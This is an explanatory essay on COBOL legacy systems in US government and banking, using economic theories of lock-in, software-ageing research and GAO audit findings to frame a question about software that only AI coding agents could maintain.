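# COBOL mainframes in government and banking as a precedent for systems that only AI can maintain

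## What COBOL systems are and when a system counts as unmaintainable

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for processing business data such as payrolls, ledgers, insurance policies and benefit claims. A committee of computer makers and government agencies designed it in 1959. Governments and banks still run COBOL programs every day, mostly on mainframes, which are large central computers built to process many transactions reliably. Caballar and Stryker (2025) repeat an estimate of 250 billion lines in production use in their explainer for IBM, *What is COBOL modernization?* People usually call such a system a legacy system, meaning an old system that still does essential work and is hard to change or replace. The history of these systems is relevant to a newer worry that AI models will write software only AI models can maintain.

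### Where COBOL came from

In the 1950s an organisation that bought a new computer usually had to rewrite its programs. In a 1959 survey, the average cost of programming an installation was $800,000, and translating those programs for new hardware cost another $600,000. That April Mary Hawes, a computer scientist at the manufacturer Burroughs, called a meeting of users, makers and academics. The group then asked the US Department of Defense, which had 225 computers running and 175 more on order, to sponsor a common business language. The drafting committee represented six manufacturers and three government agencies, and it had three months to specify an interim language. One member, Betty Holberton, doubted that it would be a stopgap. The finished specification went to the government printer in January 1960, and by December the same program, with minor changes, had run on both an RCA computer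 and a Univac. COBOL began as a way to make changing hardware cheaper, but it has since become the standard example of lock-in, where an organisation keeps a system because leaving it costs more than staying, even if it would not choose that system today.

IBM solved the hardware half of the problem in April 1964, when it announced System/360, a family of machines, from small to very large, that with few exceptions shared one set of instructions. Customers who outgrew one model could move their programs to the next. IBM preserved this compatibility in every later generation, up to today's IBM Z mainframes, so a program from decades ago can still run on a machine bought this year.

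The promise has limits, mostly when someone recompiles old source code with a newer compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). IBM's fix notice *PH64935* acknowledged that versions 5 and 6 of its compiler had rounded certain intermediate values at the 33rd decimal place instead of the 31st, and that results had differed from those of version 4.2. The fault arose only in expressions that used floating-point numbers internally. Most payroll programs would never trigger it, but the people who run them cannot know that without testing.

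### From a claim to a payment

Unemployment insurance is a good example of what these programs do, since every US state runs its own version. Claimants see only the front end, which is the claims website. In Wisconsin, they set up login credentials, give a Social Security number, apply, and then file a claim certification for each week, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Handbook for Claimants* (2020). The back end stores the records and does the calculations, and in many states it has been written in COBOL for decades.

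States differ in the details, but typically the website checks the form and writes a claim record, a string of characters in which each item (name, number, date) sits at a fixed position. The record joins a file of the day's other claims. A second file holds the wages that employers report every quarter. Overnight, the system does a batch run, a scheduled sequence of programs that processes a whole file of records at once. One program sorts the new claims by Social Security number. The next reads the claims and the wage file side by side and picks out each person's wages for the base period, the past quarters that count towards a claim. Another works out whether those wages qualify and, if so, the weekly benefit amount, which is the term the U.S. Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement* uses for the sum payable for a week of unemployment.

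People already on the rolls go through a different branch. A program reads their certifications for the week, subtracts the part of their earnings that the law counts, and writes a payment record. The last program gathers these records into one file for the state's bank and prints control totals so that accountants can check that the money going out matches the records that came in. The design suits the work because the bank wants everybody in one file, and a run that fails halfway can start again from the files it began with. However, if one program stops overnight, it can delay every payment behind it.

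The calculations are simple, but the state has written each one into law. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026), Wisconsin pays 4 per cent of the wages in the claimant's best quarter, up to $370 a week. For someone who earned $10,000 in that quarter, 4 per cent would be $400, so the cap reduces the payment to $370. If that person then earns $130 in a week of part-time work, the state disregards the first $30 and 33 per cent of the remaining $100, so it deducts $67 and pays $303. The percentages, the cap and the $30 all have to be in the program or in a table that it reads.

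### One line of arithmetic

Four states (Florida, Idaho, Mississippi and South Dakota) and the District of Columbia use a plainer rule, and divide the highest quarter's wages by 26. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the rule replaces half of an average week's pay. In COBOL, with the District's maximum of $444, it might look like this:

```
01  CLAIM-RECORD.
    05  HIGH-QTR-WAGES   PIC 9(6)V99.
    05  WEEKLY-BENEFIT   PIC 9(3)V99.

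    COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = HIGH-QTR-WAGES / 26.
    IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT > 444.00
        MOVE 444.00 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
```

The upper part describes the data and the lower part contains the instructions. PIC is short for PICTURE, a pattern for what a field may hold. Each 9 stands for one decimal digit, a number in brackets is how many times the 9 repeats, and V marks the position of the decimal point without using any storage. WEEKLY-BENEFIT has three digits before the point and two after, so 384.61 is stored as the five characters 38461. Programmers call this a fixed-point field. It suits money well because it represents every cent exactly, whereas the binary fractions that many newer languages use by default cannot represent ten cents exactly.

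For wages of $10,000.00, the division gives 384.615384... The field holds two decimals, and according to IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS 6.3 Language Reference* (2024), the extra digits are dropped unless the programmer writes ROUNDED, so the stored benefit is 384.61. With ROUNDED after WEEKLY-BENEFIT, it would be 384.62, because the first dropped digit is a 5. Fujitsu's *ROUNDED Phrase* describes the same default for another vendor's compiler, so this is how COBOL works, not just IBM's version of it.

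The gap is one cent a week, or 26 cents over the 26 weeks that the District allows. But a state can also set the rounding rule. Mass Legal Services' *How Are UI Benefits Calculated?* gives the Massachusetts rule as half the average weekly wage, rounded to the nearest dollar, which makes the weekly benefit on the same wages $385. A programmer who reads the fragment above cannot tell from the code whether the missing ROUNDED follows a legal rule, an office custom or an oversight in 1978. The question comes up whenever anyone rewrites the program, because a version in another language may round differently.

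The order of operations also matters. The compiler keeps intermediate results in temporary fields and sets the number of decimal places by its own rules. IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision* gives the maximum size of these fields as 30 digits, or 31 with a newer setting. Suppose a programmer had written the formula as one twenty-sixth times the wages, which is mathematically the same, and the compiler had reserved two decimals for the fraction. The compiler would then store the fraction as 0.03, and the benefit would come out at $300.00.

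The fragment also contains a worse bug, which affects the leading digits of the number. A claimant who earned $30,000 in the best quarter should hit the cap and receive $444. The division gives 1,153.84, but the field has only three digits before the decimal point. IBM specifies that a program with no instruction for size errors truncates the value and continues, so it stores 153.84. That is below the 444.00 cap, so the next line leaves it unchanged, and the claimant loses about $290 a week. The overflow starts at quarterly wages of $26,000, and nobody would have noticed it when such wages were rare. Any competent COBOL programmer could fix it in a minute by adding a digit to the field or an ON SIZE ERROR phrase to handle the overflow.

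Code like this needs updating even when it has no faults, because the law changes. Between the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective July 2025* (2025) and the January 2026 table, New York's maximum weekly benefit rose from $504 to $869, Michigan's allowance for each dependant rose from $12.66 to $19.33, and Virginia replaced a formula (one fiftieth of the two highest quarters) with tables in the statute. A new maximum may require changing only one number, if a previous programmer kept it in one place, but Virginia's change requires new logic. Policy also sets the divisor. Alabama now takes 1/26 of the average of the two highest quarters, but the fraction was 1/24 in the Social Security Administration's *Significant provisions of State unemployment insurance laws, January 5, 1997* (1997).

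### Why one field touches many programs

The edit that adds a digit may take only a minute, but the change can still be hard, largely because of how COBOL programs share data. The programs in a batch run all read the same records, so they must agree on which characters mean what. To save typing and keep the programs in agreement, programmers put the record layout in a library file called a copybook, which each program includes with a COPY statement. The compiler then treats the copybook's text as if the programmer had typed it there.

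IBM illustrates this with a small payroll layout that has a two-digit code, then gross pay as a signed number with five digits before the decimal point and two after, then up to 52 four-digit entries for hours. Gross pay takes up characters 3 to 9 of the record, and the first hours entry starts at character 10. If someone adds two digits to gross pay to allow for bigger salaries, pay runs to character 11 and hours start at 12. A program that still has the old layout will read characters 10 to 13 as hours, but they now hold the cents from the pay field and the first half of the real hours figure. Those characters are all digits, so nothing about them would make the program stop.

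Programmers therefore have to recompile every program that uses the copybook and convert every stored file to the new layout, and both changes have to take effect between one night's run and the next. A mismatch may also go unnoticed, because when a record is longer or shorter than a program's layout allows, IBM's compiler reports status code 04, which still counts as a successful read. Under one compatibility option, it reports plain success.

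Finding all the affected programs is hard. COPY has a REPLACING phrase that lets each program rename fields as it copies them, so a field called GROSS-PAY in one program may be C in the library and have a different name in another program. Copybooks can also include other copybooks. A text search for the name will miss some uses, and a team that has lost track of its own naming habits will not know which. A single shared layout is still much safer than two hundred retyped ones, but the programs that share it must change together.

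### Core banking systems

A core banking system is the software that keeps a bank's account records and posts every deposit, payment and interest charge. The bank's cash machines, mobile app, card network and regulatory reports all depend on it. Traditional designs follow a daily mainframe cycle. During the day, the system checks balances and notes transactions as they arrive. After the close of business, a batch run posts them in order, calculates interest and fees, and produces statements and accounting totals.

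Decimal fields matter here as they do in the benefit calculation. A balance of $1,000 at 4 per cent a year earns a little under 11 cents a day. A program that cut each day's interest to whole cents would credit 10 cents a day, or $36.50 over the year instead of the $40.00 due, so the interest field has to carry more decimal places than customers see. The programs contain such choices for every product the bank has sold, including mortgages and savings plans that closed to new customers long ago but still have holders. Together, these choices make up a large part of what the bank has promised its customers.

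A bank can also tolerate less delay than a state benefits agency. A late benefit payment causes hardship, but the state can at least make it up the following week. If a bank's balances are wrong on Monday morning, it immediately has problems with its customers and with other banks.

### Three meanings of "unmaintainable"

People say of both kinds of system that nobody can maintain them any more. They may mean any of three things.

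People who call a COBOL system unmaintainable may mean that nobody knows the language. This is the most familiar complaint and probably the easiest to deal with, given time and money. COBOL has public manuals, IBM still updates its compiler, and the fragment above took a few paragraphs to explain. An organisation that lacks COBOL programmers can train some, hire contractors, or translate the code into a language its staff know.

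People who call a system unmaintainable may mean that nobody knows that particular system. System knowledge is knowing what one system does and why, such as why the 1978 programmer left out ROUNDED, which programs rename the pay field, and what breaks if the sort step runs late. No manual contains any of that. Caballar and Stryker describe COBOL documentation as often insufficient or outdated, and where it is, a few long-serving people hold much of the knowledge in their heads. When one of them retires, the employer loses both language skill and system knowledge, and a new hire brings back only the language skill. To recover system knowledge, people have to do the slow work of reading the code against the statutes, interviewing long-serving staff while they can, and recording what the system does with real inputs so that they can check later changes against it.

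People who call a system unmaintainable may mean that it could be changed, but that the risk or cost is too high. For example, everyone involved may understand how to add one digit to gross pay, but a manager may still refuse because it means retesting scores of programs and converting the files in one night, with payments due in the morning. COBOL lessons and interviews with retirees would do little to change that decision. A good test environment, a way to make the change in smaller steps, or a budget that matches the risk would help. Caballar and Stryker recommend starting small, and they also describe encapsulation, which puts a modern interface around the old programs and leaves their code alone. That is sensible advice for a system that is risky to change, though it comes from a company that sells the mainframes on which the old code would keep running. Encapsulation does nothing to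 preserve system knowledge, and may let it fade faster, since fewer people will have reason to look at the code.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine that an experienced COBOL programmer from another state joins the team. If the backlog starts to clear within weeks, the team lacked language skill. If she spends a year asking questions that no one can answer, the team had lost its knowledge of the system. If she finds the right change in a month but approval takes three years, the obstacle was risk or money. In practice these problems overlap and make each other worse. For example, a team that does not understand its system cannot predict what a change will do, so every change looks dangerous. It still matters which problem applied in each failure or rescue, because an organisation that misdiagnoses its trouble will spend money on the wrong remedy. Recruiting retired COBOL programmers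 in an emergency, for example, helps with system knowledge only if they once worked on that system.

### AI-only systems

An AI coding agent is an AI model that works on code over many steps with little human input. A person gives it a task, such as raising a benefit cap, and it searches the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. An organisation that hands enough of its maintenance to such agents may end up with an AI-only system, meaning one that no available human team could understand and change safely within the time its users can wait.

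In that definition, "available" excludes an engineer who could do the work but is employed elsewhere. The deadline depends on how long users will wait, so the same code might be AI-only when it runs a weekly benefit payment but manageable when it produces annual statistics and a team could take six months to learn it. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Software that an agent wrote last week is not AI-only if people can learn it in time, while a COBOL system from 1975 would be if its last experts had left and only agents could still change it safely. People may also lack some skill other than the programming language, so an AI-only system could be written in a language that millions of people read. The definition doesn't specify how good the agents are, so there may be changes that neither people nor agents can make.

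Organisations have more than sixty years of experience with COBOL software that outlived the people who understood it. What can we learn from that experience about how organisations come to depend on such systems and what the dependence costs them, and how far does it apply when only AI agents are left to maintain the software?

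## Why theory expects old systems to survive

Economists and software researchers have several explanations for why sensible people can keep an old system for decades. Most people assume neglect when a state agency still pays benefits with programs from the 1970s, but these explanations offer other reasons. Researchers developed most of them between 1980 and 1995, usually while studying other subjects, such as typewriters or factories. The explanations differ on whether keeping the old system is wasteful and on what would finally make its owner replace it.

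### Path dependence

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Around 1870 a Milwaukee printer, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to make its typebars jam less often, and in 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over production. At the start of the 1880s, probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States. Rivals soon sold machines that had no typebars and a more sensible keyboard, but between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

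David traced QWERTY's survival to three conditions. First, machines and skills had to match, so a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keyboard. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better buy, and each machine sold gave people more reason to learn QWERTY. Third, typists who had learned one layout could not easily learn another. Manufacturers could by then change a keyboard quite easily, so they adapted the machines to the typists. IBM's policy of keeping old programs running on new mainframes followed the same logic, since its customers could replace a machine far more easily than the programs they had written for it.

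Another economist, Brian Arthur, supplied the mathematics. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology gets better as more people adopt it. Suppose, for example, that people who prefer A get 10 from A and 8 from B, that the others get the reverse, and that each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. Buyers arrive in random order. At first everyone buys their favourite, and the lead drifts randomly between A and B. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its extra value (more than 2) outweighs the preference for B, and everybody buys A from then on. In the model, one technology is certain to get this far ahead eventually, but nobody can predict which one, even if they know exactly what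 buyers want.

Once technology A has a large enough lead over B, a small subsidy for B achieves nothing, because the gap widens with every purchase. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that expectations can strengthen this effect, since people who expect A to win have another reason to buy it. Arthur's examples in 1983 included a programming language, FORTRAN rather than COBOL. He thought that engineers had good reasons to adopt FORTRAN in the 1950s, and that by the time conditions changed, users and their equipment had adjusted to it.

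Increasing returns are a good explanation of why a bank that needed a new program in 1975 wrote it in COBOL, since its staff, compilers and existing files all favored that choice. They are a weaker explanation of why the same program is still running. The buyers in Arthur's model keep their old equipment until it wears out and then have to choose again. A program doesn't wear out, and because IBM's newer mainframes can run programs written for older ones, replacing the machine doesn't force a choice either.

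Another difference is that a bank can drop COBOL without any other bank doing the same, whereas typists and offices depended on one another's choices. Railways are a closer parallel. According to the EH.Net survey *Path Dependence*, railway companies are reluctant to change their gauge unless neighbouring lines do too, which adds the cost of coordination to the cost of moving the rails. With COBOL, the coordination is mostly inside the organisation, among programs that share a copybook and so have to change together.

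Some of the things that keep an old system in place are outside the computer. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the information channels and codes that an organisation needs to function with highly durable capital assets. A benefits agency's codes would include the claim types that clerks know by number and the format in which employers report wages. An agency that replaces its system has to reproduce these codes or retrain everyone who uses them, including people it doesn't employ.

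### Does survival mean that something went wrong?

David thought the typewriter industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard. The best-known objection is *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), in which Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases. In the first, an early choice shapes what follows but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, which they call third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better, feasible course, then or later, and still did not take it. They see a real failure only in this last case, and argue that economists who find the first two everywhere have wrongly treated them as evidence of the third.

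Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable lock-in is rare because somebody could usually make money by preventing it. In a table of payoffs they take from Arthur, the first user gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B overtakes A once enough people have adopted it. If every user looks only at his own payoff, everyone picks A. But if each technology has an owner who expects 100 users, they calculate that B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early users, against 1,450 for A's owner, so B should win. They also disputed the common belief that VHS, an inferior video format, had beaten Betamax by luck. In their account, VHS won because it could record for longer, which was what buyers wanted.

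The keyboard example is also disputed. David relied partly on US Navy experiments in which the gains from a rival layout covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the case highly problematic, and Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David maintained that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics had presumed. Whoever is right about typewriters, a technology's survival is poor evidence that it is bad.

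COBOL may have survived without anyone making an avoidable error. An organisation that chose it in 1970 got a language that suited payments and was supported by several manufacturers, and programs that still work. Choices like a three-digit benefit field look more like bad luck, since few people in 1970 were planning for the wages of 2026. To show that an organisation made an avoidable error, a critic would need to find a date when it had a better option, knew it was better, and could have carried it out.

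Governments may be more likely than private firms to keep inferior systems. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked in to inferior choices, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known." A bank that keeps a bad system loses money, and a competitor or a new owner can profit from that. Nobody profits from correcting a state's mistake, and claimants can't take their claims to another state.

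### Switching costs

A switching cost is everything a buyer loses or spends in moving from one system to another, including the risk that the move fails. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) examines how sellers respond to these costs. When a customer will buy from the same firm repeatedly, or will need its parts and repairs, and would find it costly to leave, the firm can raise its prices later. Rival firms know this and compete hard for the first sale, so buyers typically get a bargain at the start and pay high prices afterwards. In the simplest models, the bargain fully offsets the later prices. Farrell and Klemperer think buyers usually do worse than that, and that switching costs probably raise prices on balance.

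A mainframe customer is roughly in the position of a locked-in buyer, because it has to buy processors, compilers and support every year. So is an agency whose maintenance contractor employs the only people who know the code. Even if the original deal was fair, the officials who got the bargain in 1970 are not the ones paying the bills now. But the seller did not create all of the cost of leaving. If an agency wrote its own programs, most of that cost comes from replacing the agency's own work, because somebody has to find, understand and rewrite thousands of rules. A price cut by the seller makes staying more attractive, but customers would still be locked in to a public supplier that charged no mark-up.

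### The value of waiting

Replacing a core system is close to a textbook case of an irreversible investment, because a failed benefits system, for example, can't be resold. Dixit and Pindyck's (1994) book on such decisions explains that when a firm can't undo an investment and the future is uncertain, it gains something by waiting for better information, even though that information will never be complete. In an earlier working paper, Pindyck put the same idea in terms of options. A firm that invests "kills" its option to invest later, and the value of that lost option is part of the cost of the project.

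McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modelled a project whose benefits and costs both change unpredictably. They found that, for reasonable inputs, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project. An owner who follows a rule like this will turn down many projects that look profitable on paper, and will seem timid to an outsider who simply compares benefits with costs.

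However, waiting has value only while the option to act later remains. A firm that delays building a factory can usually build it next year on similar terms, but an agency whose last experts are about to retire may not be able to replace its system on similar terms later.

### What happens to the software meanwhile

Software, unlike a typewriter, changes all the time. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, reported that some 70 per cent of US spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance rather than development. He proposed, among other laws, that a program people use in the real world must keep changing or become less and less useful, and that these changes make it more complex and worsen its structure unless programmers do extra work to prevent this. According to a passage quoted in Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution*, the process continues until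 somebody judges it "more cost effective to replace the system with a recreated version."

Lehman qualified the word "law" in another 1980 paper, writing that the evolution of programs is not a natural process, because people make all the changes. A manager can decide to pay for tidying up the code. The laws describe what tends to happen when managers pay only for the changes that users ask for.

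David Parnas, a software engineer, described the decay in more detail in a 1994 paper on software ageing. One cause he gave is a failure to update software as users' needs change. The first program he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want to use it. He expected dissatisfied users to move to a new product once the benefits outweighed the costs of retraining and converting. That may be true of people who choose their own software, but benefit claimants can't choose, and a bank's customers see only the app, so a new front end can satisfy them while the back end stays the same.

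He called the other cause "ignorant surgery", meaning changes by people who don't understand the original design. For example, the District of Columbia's benefit calculation has a three-digit field that overflows at high wages. Suppose a hurried programmer leaves the field alone and adds a line at the top that pays $444 and skips the division if wages exceed $11,544 (26 times the $444 cap). This works until the legislature raises the cap to $500 some years later and another programmer changes 444 to 500 in the original cap line but not in the patch. Someone with wages of $13,000 should now get $500 but still gets $444, because the patch handles the claim first. To change the program safely, people now have to know both the design and the exception. In a passage that Eclipse reprints, Parnas said that after many such changes the original designers no longer understand the product, and the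 people who made the changes never did.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than the program text. This theory is close to what the previous section called system knowledge. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Theory of a program*, Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The computer may go on running the program and producing useful results, and people notice the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

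Naur allowed that a new team could revive a program by rebuilding its theory, but he doubted that documents could convey that theory. *Dave's Paper Notes* calls this his most contentious point, and it is probably too strong. Old test cases and a note saying "truncate, do not round, see statute" would help a new team. But his argument requires only that documents never hold enough and that rebuilding the rest takes a long time, which few people who have inherited an undocumented system would dispute.

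Naur's argument also creates a problem for Lehman's stopping rule, under which an owner replaces a program when keeping it costs more than replacing it. If the people who understand the program leave, keeping it becomes more expensive, but so does replacing it, since someone has to work out what the old program does before writing a new one that does the same. The two costs may rise together for years, and replacement may never become the cheaper option.

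### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these mechanisms interact. Suppose an agency's old system costs $30 million a year to run and a new one would cost $10 million. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a saving of $20 million a year for ever is worth S = $400 million today. Building the new system costs C = $200 million. The project succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the agency has lost the $200 million, suffers another D = $50 million of damage from late payments and repairs, and goes back to the old system. The value of replacing now is then

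V = pS − C − (1 − p)D

If p is 0.6, V = 240 − 200 − 20 = $20 million, so the agency should start.

A manager who expects to leave in four years may see it differently. She counts only four years of savings, or $80 million, and gets 48 − 200 − 20 = −$172 million. She can do the arithmetic correctly and care about the system and still get this result, because she would bear the costs and her successors would get most of the benefits.

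The $20 million is also sensitive to the assumptions. If the interest rate is 6 per cent, S falls to $333 million and V becomes −$20 million. The result depends, too, on the savings lasting for ever. At 5 per cent, the project needs about 51 years of savings to break even, and if the new system needs replacing after 30 years, V is about −$36 million. Defenders of an old system therefore have a point when they say that the new one will become a legacy system too.

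Suppose the agency can spend $10 million on a pilot this year, say by converting one small benefit programme, and that the pilot raises p to 0.8. Replacement a year from now would be worth 320 − 200 − 10 = $110 million. Discounted for one year, this is about $105 million, or about $95 million after paying for the pilot. The agency therefore does better to run the pilot and wait, even though replacing the system now would be worth more than it costs. Raising p to 0.63 would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

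A pilot can be worth paying for even if it improves nothing and only shows the agency its chance of success. Suppose half of such projects are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance, and the agency can't tell which it has. The average is still 0.6. An easy project is worth $155 million and a hard one −$115 million. If the pilot reveals which it is, the agency goes ahead only with an easy one, and the plan is worth about $64 million after discounting and the cost of the pilot. This is the value of waiting in Dixit and Pindyck's sense, and it comes entirely from the agency's ability to turn down a hard project.

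If the agency waits a year without running a pilot and nothing changes, it loses about $1 million. But if retirements lower p by three percentage points every year, V falls to $6.5 million next year and −$7 million the year after. Replacement breaks even at p = 250/450, or about 0.556, and below that it never pays unless something else changes. The table shows how quickly the case for replacement weakens and how much the new system would have to save each year to make up for it.

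| Chance of success | Value of replacing now | Yearly saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +$110m | $13.1m |
| 0.6 | +$20m | $18.3m |
| 0.5 | −$25m | $22.5m |
| 0.4 | −$70m | $28.8m |
| 0.3 | −$115m | $39.2m |

The last column bears on Lehman's rule. If the departure of experts cuts p from 0.6 to 0.4, the old system's yearly running cost has to rise by more than $10 million before the case for replacement is as strong as it was. The column also shows that an agency loses bargaining power when it loses its knowledge of the system, because the supplier can raise its yearly charges further before the agency would do better to leave. The supplier could add $2.5 million at p = 0.5 and about $19 million at p = 0.3.

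The formula leaves out a lot, including projects that overrun, succeed in part, or fail after ten years instead of one. I would not trust its dollar figures, but the signs and thresholds are useful.

 

### Predictions that evidence could check

Each mechanism would leave different traces in the record of who replaced a system and when.

| If the main cause is | Who replaces first | When, or after what shock |
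|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Newcomers with no old programs, such as recently founded banks | Established owners move in a bunch, once programmers and tools become scarce |
| Switching costs | Owners of small systems with few connections | At a price rise, a contract renewal, or a merger that forces a conversion anyway |
| The value of waiting | Owners who have run a pilot or watched a similar organisation succeed | Soon after good news about the risk, while a public failure elsewhere causes delay |
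| Growing complexity | Owners whose rules change most often | After the cost of routine changes has climbed for years |
| Lost system knowledge | Owners who still have their experts | Before the experts leave, or else hardly at all |
| Short horizons | Owners with long-serving managers or secure funding over many years | After a change in tenure or budgeting, with the system itself unchanged |

Some of these predictions conflict. If Lehman's growing complexity matters most, systems whose rules change every year should deteriorate sooner than those whose rules rarely change. If Naur's argument matters most, the rarely changed systems are the ones in danger, because frequent changes keep a team in practice, and nobody has had a reason to open a rarely changed system's code since the last expert left. Comparing systems in states whose legislatures change the rules often with those in states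 whose legislatures rarely do could in principle show which effect is stronger.

Naur's argument also implies that if lost knowledge is the problem, an agency should struggle much more with new rules than with extra volume. If claims rise suddenly but the rules stay the same, the program doesn't need to change, so even one that no one understands anymore should keep working if the computer has enough capacity. But adding a new kind of benefit by a deadline requires someone who understands the code.

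### Is neglect needed to explain survival?

An organisation may keep its old system even when its decision-makers reason correctly. In the example, an owner who counts every cost and benefit correctly may refuse to replace the system because p is 0.5, or postpone because a pilot is worth more. A manager with a four-year horizon also refuses, for reasons that make sense to her but cost the public money. Her refusal is a failure of incentives, which teaching her about modern technology would not fix.

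Neglect explains the absence of cheap precautions better than it explains the survival of old systems. When p is 0.6, each percentage point of p is worth $4.5 million to the agency. If it could keep one point by paying a retiring programmer $300,000 to spend a year writing notes and training a successor, none of the theories above gives it a reason to refuse. They justify leaving the old system in place, but they also make it more important to look after the people who understand it. An agency that has postponed replacement for twenty years, with no pilot, no inventory of its programs and no successor for its last expert, has been letting its option to replace the system expire.

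Neglect of this kind can also make the failure to replace a system look justified later. Suppose an agency could have replaced its system in 1995 with p at 0.8, did nothing, and has p at 0.5 today. A consultant who applies the formula now will correctly advise against replacement, and the agency will look prudent. Liebowitz and Margolis count a lock-in as avoidable if a feasible improvement existed at some time in the past, even if none exists now, so their definition covers this case. But applying it requires finding out what p was in 1995.

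### Why theory cannot diagnose a particular system

Nobody can observe p, the probability that a replacement project works, because an agency runs the project once and sees only whether it succeeded. If one honest official estimates p at 0.50 and another at 0.65, the first calculates an expected value of −$25 million and the second +$42.5 million, and neither has experience that could show who is right. An official who has already made up her mind can choose a p that supports her decision. The damage from failure and the future price of mainframe support are nearly as uncertain.

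The mechanisms also produce the same visible result. A bank that still runs a ledger program from 1975 may have a good program, an expensive supplier, a sensible wish to see how its competitors fare, a chief executive who retires in two years, or all of these. Neither the age of the code nor the fact that the bank considered replacement and declined helps to identify which explanations apply.

Documents from the time would help more: the cost and risk estimates managers had when they decided against replacing the system, the supplier's contract and its price rises, and a record of who understood the system and when they left. If an auditor or an inquiry has collected such papers, researchers can tell which mechanism was at work. Without them, any of the theories will fit, and a writer's choice among them mostly reflects what the writer already thought about government or banks.

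## What auditors found in government systems

Government auditors have collected some of the documents that could show why a particular system has survived. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, has twice ranked the federal systems most in need of modernising. Its reports give each system's age and running costs, along with its managers' plans and their reasons for delay.

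### How the auditors make a list

For GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), auditors asked each of 24 large agencies to name the three systems that most needed modernising, which gave them a list of 69. Using information the agencies supplied, GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, for a maximum of 100 points. A system that started before 1975 got ten points, and one in a language that its agency considers outdated got five. Known security holes that only modernising can close were worth up to ten points, and annual running costs up to five. Eleven systems scored 51 or more, and the rest scored 48 or less.

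One of the eleven holds business taxpayers' accounts for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. On GAO's scale it gets ten points for dating from 1965 and five each for its language, for costing more than $20 million a year, and for being unable to support "zero trust", a security design that checks users at every step. It gets none for old hardware, because its oldest machine had been in place for only a year. Language is worth only five points, so a COBOL system makes the list mostly because of its age, cost and importance.

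The auditors then asked for the modernisation plan for each of the eleven systems and checked whether it included milestones, a description of the work, and an account of what would happen to the old system. They read the plans and interviewed officials. The scores rest on weaker evidence, because GAO based them on attributes that the agencies reported. Agencies may have reason to nominate their worst systems to get money, or to leave them out to avoid embarrassment.

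Agencies also define "legacy system" differently. The Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it is due to retire within three years, so a system with no retirement date isn't legacy, however old it is. Even so, the department nominated a contract payment system from 1964 that has no modernisation plan.

### Two lists, six years apart

GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) covers ten systems chosen from 65 nominated. They were between about 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Only two of the ten had complete modernization plans, and three had no plan at all.

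By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten, at the Department of Defense, the Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish in 2035. The Department of Homeland Security had no completion date and told GAO it did not intend to set one. Agencies had done somewhat better with the other 55 systems on the original list, finishing 25 of them. In 2019, GAO had also collected 94 examples of modernisations that agencies considered successful, but the systems that score worst seem to take longest.

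The 2025 list has 11 systems in 10 agencies, aged from about 23 to 60 years, with a combined running cost of about $754 million a year. Eight use outdated languages, seven have known security vulnerabilities that the agency can't fix without modernising, and four have some unsupported hardware or software. Three have complete modernisation plans, six have partial plans and two have none. The total running cost is about twice that of the earlier list, but the two totals aren't directly comparable because most of the systems are different. The business tax system alone accounts for $332 million of the 2025 total.

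GAO describes five of the eleven systems as running COBOL or assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Vendors still support the hardware, software and operating system of all five. The four systems with unsupported parts are a fingerprint and biometrics database, a control system for dams, a set of aviation information systems and a radiation monitoring network, all younger than the oldest mainframe systems on the list. This pattern is what one would expect from IBM's compatibility policy, but the policy does not replace the people who understand the programs. The developers and technical experts on the Defense contract system are over 60 on average.

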